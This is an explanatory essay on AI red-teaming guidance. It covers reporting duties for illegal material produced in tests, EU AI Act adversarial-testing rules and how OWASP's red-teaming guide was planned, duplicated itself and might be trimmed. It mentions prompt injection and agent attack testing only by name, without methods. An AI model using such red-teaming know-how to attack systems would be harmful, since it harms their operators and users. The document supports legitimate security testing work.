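Testers may produce illegal material by accident. The Tech Coalition says that companies must report illegal child sexual abuse content found during red teaming to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the relevant authority. Companies can use its standard template to tell NCMEC that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps investigators set priorities. The Coalition also advises companies to prepare a reporting procedure in advance and to distinguish test results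 from material that users encountered.

Deliberately trying to generate child sexual abuse material may itself be illegal, so teams often test lawful substitutes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban on certain AI systems that generate such material. Its preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence. A team therefore needs legal advice before it starts.

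That regulation amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It gave businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), but it didn't change the main duty on adversarial testing. That duty, in the Act's *Article 55*, has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

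These providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market, with internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Article 55 therefore doesn't always require outside testers, and it sets no minimum number of attack attempts or maximum attack success rate.

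An annex of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation to describe the evaluation methods, metrics and results, and any internal or external red teaming. Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models.

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts, request access to the model and its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. Before requesting access, the AI Office may ask about the provider's internal testing, which will be easier to answer if the provider has complete findings.

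Article 55 doesn't apply to the shop, which rents its model, but it may apply to the AI company that supplies it.

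## How a guide is kept from sprawling

A guide sprawls when it grows beyond what its readers can use or its authors can keep current. Refund fraud, judges' error rates, severity formulas and European law all have some claim to a place in a red-teaming guide, and on a volunteer project someone is usually willing to write the extra page. OWASP's team worried about sprawl from the start, and its planning papers let us compare what it intended with what it published.

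### OWASP's plan

The June 2024 proposal went through three versions in a week. In its revision history, Sankar and Dunn recorded "more focus" for the second and "more details" for the third. Next to the planned guidelines and checklists, they noted a colleague's warning about scope creep and suggested that this material might need several documents. They also expected readers to have "high information overload and low attention span".

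Sankar and Dunn postponed one large job, mapping OWASP's Top 10 to frameworks such as NIST's and MITRE's. John Sotiropoulos, who led the project's work on standards, doubted the mapping's value. In a note on the proposal, he wrote that few people use mappings except those who compile compliance documents or vendor reports, and that an explanation of how the standards fit together was missing.

Work on the guide began in September. *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), the team's planning slides, divides the work into stages. The team would first define generative AI red teaming and explain the context, then cover guidelines, methodology and best practices, and finally metrics, benchmarks, datasets, frameworks, tools and prompt banks. This order is sensible because the later material depends on the definitions, and the tools and datasets, which go out of date fastest, come last.

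In a comment on the slides, "Steve" (presumably Steve Wilson, one of the guide's reviewers) advised the team to "keep the first version tight, and focused". He warned that such projects can get out of control. Because other groups were working on the same subject, he thought it better to release something soon and expand it later.

Contributors got looser instructions. According to the slides, they should follow the outline but not worry about wordsmithing, overlap or relevance, and whatever they sent would be merged. This is a reasonable way to get text from busy volunteers, and 27 people eventually contributed. But it leaves most of the cutting until the end, when there is least time for it.

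### What OWASP published

The table compares two versions of the team's plan with the documents on the initiative's own page, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*.

| Document | Roadmap of 7 November 2024 | Later plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the guide | February 2025 | March 2025 | January 2025 |
| Testing guide for the Top 10 | March 2025 | May 2025 | Not on the page |
| Guide to one attack scenario | April 2025 | July 2025 | Not on the page |
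| Second version of the guide | July 2025 | No longer planned | Not on the page |

OWASP announced version 1 on 22 January 2025, seven weeks ahead of the schedule the team drew up in mid-November. Under that schedule, public comment would have stayed open for another nine days, and a "fatal flaw" release, a near-final version that reviewers check only for serious errors, would have followed in late February.

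The stages were dropped along with the schedule. The 76-page guide includes material from every stage but has no prompt bank. One appendix covers metrics, another covers tools and datasets, and two more cover monitoring and agents. Together, the appendices take up 20 pages, about a quarter of the guide.

The team did keep some sections short. It summarised agent testing in three pages and left the detail to a separate document, and it limited the threat modelling section to a summary of a longer guide that OWASP was still writing.

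Releasing the guide early gave readers something to use and criticise, and OWASP asked in the announcement whether any sections felt "redundant or missing". Expanding the guide later proved harder than the comment on the slides had suggested. The team had considered releasing a new version every three months, but nearly two years later the initiative's page lists no second version.

There is only weak evidence that the red-teaming manual of October 2026, which the initiative's page does list, is the guide's second version, published fifteen months late. OWASP numbers the manual 1.0 and lists it beside the guide, and the team had replaced the second version with the scenario guide in its plans. The manual may belong to the series of papers on practical procedures that OWASP promised in the 2025 guide. OWASP could add a sentence to each download page so that readers who have both documents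 don't have to guess whether to follow the guide's eleven activities or the manual's eight phases.

### Repetition in the 2025 guide

The monitoring appendix shows the clearest signs of haste. OWASP lists 18 practices for reliability and performance and 10 for security. Three practices appear twice in the first list, and eight of the ten in the second also appear in the first, so the 28 entries contain only 17 different practices. Before the lists, the appendix defines observability twice (roughly, how well staff can see what a system is doing inside). It also repeats a point about attacks that trigger no alert.

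A wrong cross-reference may keep readers from finding an appendix. OWASP's best-practices chapter refers them to Appendix D, which covers agents, for monitoring guidance that is actually in Appendix C.

The best-practices chapter also has duplicate entries. Two consecutive ones, "Realistic Simulation Environments" and "Real-World Test Environments", both recommend imitating the live product with a mix of user types, usage patterns and attackers. Two others both recommend starting red teaming early in development.

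A quick start has to repeat parts of the main text, because many people will read nothing else. Repetition becomes a problem when the versions differ. The executive summary lists five threats, the quick start lists seven risks, the introduction lists six and the chapter on risks lists three. Only one of these lists includes supply-chain risk. A beginner has to choose between them, and anyone updating the guide has to remember to change all four.

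The duplicates probably came from merging several people's text in a hurry, which the instructions to contributors invited. They would have been easy to catch, because sorting the 28 monitoring entries alphabetically puts all eleven repeats next to their originals.

Releasing the guide in January was probably still the right decision, because readers can skip a repeated paragraph and waiting would have meant seven weeks without a guide. The mistake was leaving no time for a corrected edition soon afterwards, when the contributors still remembered who had written what.

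### Ways to limit growth

A short guide can still stray from its subject. On OWASP's short web page about AI red teaming, the second paragraph and all four FAQ answers are about AI risk management. An editor also needs somewhere to put useful material that doesn't belong in the main text.

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides its guidance into a main guide and annexes. It published the first version of the main guide in September 2024, but decided that the attack stage needed more practical advice. In March 2025 it added an annex with lessons from its test of a retrieval system. The annex follows the same fifteen steps as the main guide, with the most detail on the five attack steps. A third document contains sample deliverables, including a spreadsheet of attack scenarios and slides for the final report.

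With this structure, a manager can read the main guide while a tester works from the annex, and both use the same step numbers. The institute could add an annex on agents without rewriting the main guide. One drawback is that the annex refers to sections of the main guide by number, so renumbering those sections means editing the annex. Another is that the samples, which beginners might find most useful, are only in Japanese.

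OWASP has moved towards a separate document for each subject. At a meeting in November 2024, the red-teaming team discussed having "a decent sized Red Teaming Guide" and putting the details elsewhere. OWASP can now update the manual, the product survey and the vendor criteria on separate schedules. A reader in December can see from the survey's "Q2 2026" label that it is at least five months old.

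Details about tools go out of date quickly. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools, using facts the site last checked on 9 November. Promptfoo, garak and Inspect had all released new versions in the four weeks before that. The site listed 1.1.0 as the latest version of PyRIT, which is now at 1.2.1. At least five of the 30 entries in OWASP's January 2025 table have since changed address or owner. The monitoring appendix is affected too, because it links to a product from Lakera, which OWASP says Check Point has bought.

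A third method is to fix the number of items. Editors can add a new risk to a Top 10 only if they drop or combine others, so they have to decide which risks matter most. But this doesn't limit the length of each entry. According to Cyber Security News, every risk in the 2026 list comes with descriptions of attacks, production scenarios and layers of mitigation, and an appendix maps all ten to outside standards.

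A limit of ten entries per list doesn't limit the number of lists. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) covers 51 vulnerabilities from four lists, so at least one list has more than ten.

Linking to outside catalogues can save the most space. According to NeuralTrust, the manual refers to both of OWASP's Top 10 lists, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's framework. OWASP's testing page refers readers to a separate guide to red-teaming agents and to the rest of the AI Exchange for the full set of threats.

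Links fail when their targets move, though. In the 2025 guide, the reference for agent testing leads to an unfinished draft on Google Docs. Several of the 46 references are bare Google Docs addresses with no title, and one appears twice. If such a document moves, the reader doesn't know what to search for. One added line with the title, version and date would help the reader find it.

### How OWASP's web testing guide grew

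OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide has been growing for two decades. It began in 2003 and reached its third version in September 2008, according to OWASP's *Testing Guide Frontispiece* (2014). That version was a 349-page book with 66 tests in nine categories.

For version 4, OWASP wanted a more readable guide and planned to drop sections that were "not really useful". It also planned to add new attack techniques and a section on client-side security, meaning the security of the part of an application that runs in the user's browser. An archived project page lists a February 2013 release but has no download. The guide came out in September 2014.

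Minded Security (2014) reported that OWASP had renamed, removed or reworked some sections of its Testing Guide. But the new version also had additional chapters and more test cases than the old one, according to SecurityWeek's *OWASP Releases New Testing Guide*.

Later versions followed the same pattern. The first ten changes that OWASP's *Releases* lists for version 4.2 are all additions, including four new tests and another appendix. OWASP's *Web Application Security Testing* numbers the categories up to 12 in the development version.

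An even older OWASP guide to web security grew faster. Its version 2.0 took three years and was three times as long as the previous version, with about ten times as many controls, according to slides from a 2005 talk at the Black Hat security conference.

Most of the testing guide's growth is not sprawl. One of the new tests in version 4.2 covers GraphQL, a language that didn't exist in 2008 and that programs use to request data. Testers also don't need to read the whole guide. Someone testing a login page can read only the tests for login pages.

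Each test in the guide has an identifier, such as WSTG-INFO-02 for the second information-gathering test, which can change between versions. OWASP acknowledges that, as the guide grows, this causes problems for people who cite it. It advises them to include the version, as in WSTG-v41-INFO-02, and to link to that version's pages, which it intends to keep at the same address. A red-teaming guide should use versioned identifiers and permanent links from its first release, so that readers can still look up the test cited in a three-year-old finding.

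### The case for a long guide

Editors can easily miss the harm that cutting does, because readers don't complain when a guide omits a risk they have never heard of. If OWASP had dropped the agent appendix to save three pages, the shop might not have thought to test for missing alerts or poor logs. Expert opinion is also an uncertain basis for deciding what to cut, as the Top 10 vote on misinformation showed.

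Splitting a guide can also shift work from its authors to its readers. Someone using OWASP's material to plan a thorough test of the shop's assistant might want the manual, both Top 10 lists, the agent red-teaming guide, the severity scoring system, the survey of products and the vendor criteria. These seven documents have different publication dates and overlapping categories. OWASP also keeps publishing more, and released a new edition of a guide to generating exploits with language models a week after the manual.

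OWASP built the crosswalk partly to deal with this kind of problem, and describes it as a way to connect its own guidance with established security, risk and compliance frameworks. This is close to the job that Sankar and Dunn postponed in 2024. Splitting guidance across documents makes each one shorter but adds the work of maintaining the connections between them. With 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, there are 1,275 possible pairs to check, and each new vulnerability adds another 25.

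The alternative is to keep everything in one place. OWASP's *AI Exchange* offers 384 pages of constantly changing advice on securing AI, along with a page of essentials, an AI assistant and a "threat advisor". A security engineer who knows what to look for can probably find it faster there than in seven separate files. Beginners who have never heard of indirect prompt injection won't search for it, so the essentials page has to be good. Constant revision is also awkward for an auditor, who may need to know what the advice was on the day of a test.

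Both sides rely mostly on common sense, so a small trial would help. OWASP could give one group of security staff a short guide with annexes and another group a single long site, ask both groups to plan a test of the same product, and compare the time they took and the risks they missed.

Until then, it seems reasonable to set different length limits for different kinds of text. Text that people read in order, such as a methodology, should be short enough to finish in one sitting. Reference material can be much longer if each entry has a stable identifier, a date and someone responsible for it.

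### A test for each proposed item

The test below is an inference from these cases, not an established method, and it needs trying out on a real guide. When someone proposes an addition, the editor asks four questions:

- Who will use it?
- Which decision will it help them make?
- How fast will it go out of date?
- Who will maintain it?

An item stays out of the guide if nobody can name who would use it and what decision it would inform. Material that most readers need and that changes slowly belongs in the core, while material for only some readers goes in an annex. Anything that goes out of date quickly belongs in its own dated document, or the guide can link to another group's version if that group already maintains a good one.

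Here is the test applied to six items, five of them from the 2025 guide. The mapping is from the crosswalk.

| Item | Who uses it | For which decision | How fast it ages | Who maintains it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Everyone involved in a test | Whether to start, stop or restart | Slowly | The guide's editors | Core |
| Twelve categories of agent test | Teams whose product can take actions | Which tests to add to the plan | Over a year or two | The authors of the separate agent guide | Annex, with one line for each category and a link |
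| Monitoring after launch | Staff who run the product | Which alerts to set up | Over a year or two | Specialists in running AI products | Separate document, with one test kept in the core |
| Table of 30 tools | Testers and buyers | Which tools to try | Within weeks | A named person who checks it every quarter | Separate dated document, with selection criteria kept in the core |
| Mapping to 25 frameworks | Compliance staff | Whether a test helps to meet a requirement | Whenever a framework changes | The crosswalk's maintainers | Link |
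| Profiles of five unnamed organisations | Unclear | None | Over a year or two | Nobody outside can check them | Leave out |

Monitoring is the hardest of the six to place. OWASP concedes in the appendix that setting up monitoring isn't the red team's job, but argues that the two activities overlap because a model's behaviour can drift after launch. That is true, and testers do need to know whether their attacks trigger alerts, but one instruction to check this would be enough. The staff who run the product may well need the appendix's seven pages on processor use, response times and dashboards, but they are unlikely to look for them at the back of a red-teaming guide.

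OWASP spends about two pages on profiles of how five unnamed organizations, "Organization A" to "Organization E", carry out red teaming. A reader learns, for example, that one combines outside experts with automated attacks, but can't look up the original account or check whether the practice has changed. Microsoft's published cases are more useful because they name the company and explain what went wrong. A profile like that could be worth including if it helped a reader choose between two ways of working.

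The 2025 guide would have been about 15 pages, or a fifth, shorter if it had dropped the profiles and moved the monitoring advice, tools and datasets elsewhere. Most readers would have lost little, as long as the links to the moved material worked.

The test doesn't catch duplicates, since both copies of the same advice get the same answers, so the editor also has to compare each new item with what the guide already contains. The test can also exclude advice about rare disasters, because it may be hard to name anyone who needs advice about a failure that no product has yet suffered. For severe, irreversible harm, the guide should keep at least one line and a link, even when the answers to the test are weak.

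A volunteer who promises quarterly updates may change jobs, so every item outside the core should carry a review date. If nobody has checked the item by then, the editors should label it out of date and remove it from the next release. The old release should stay online for anyone whose reports cite it.
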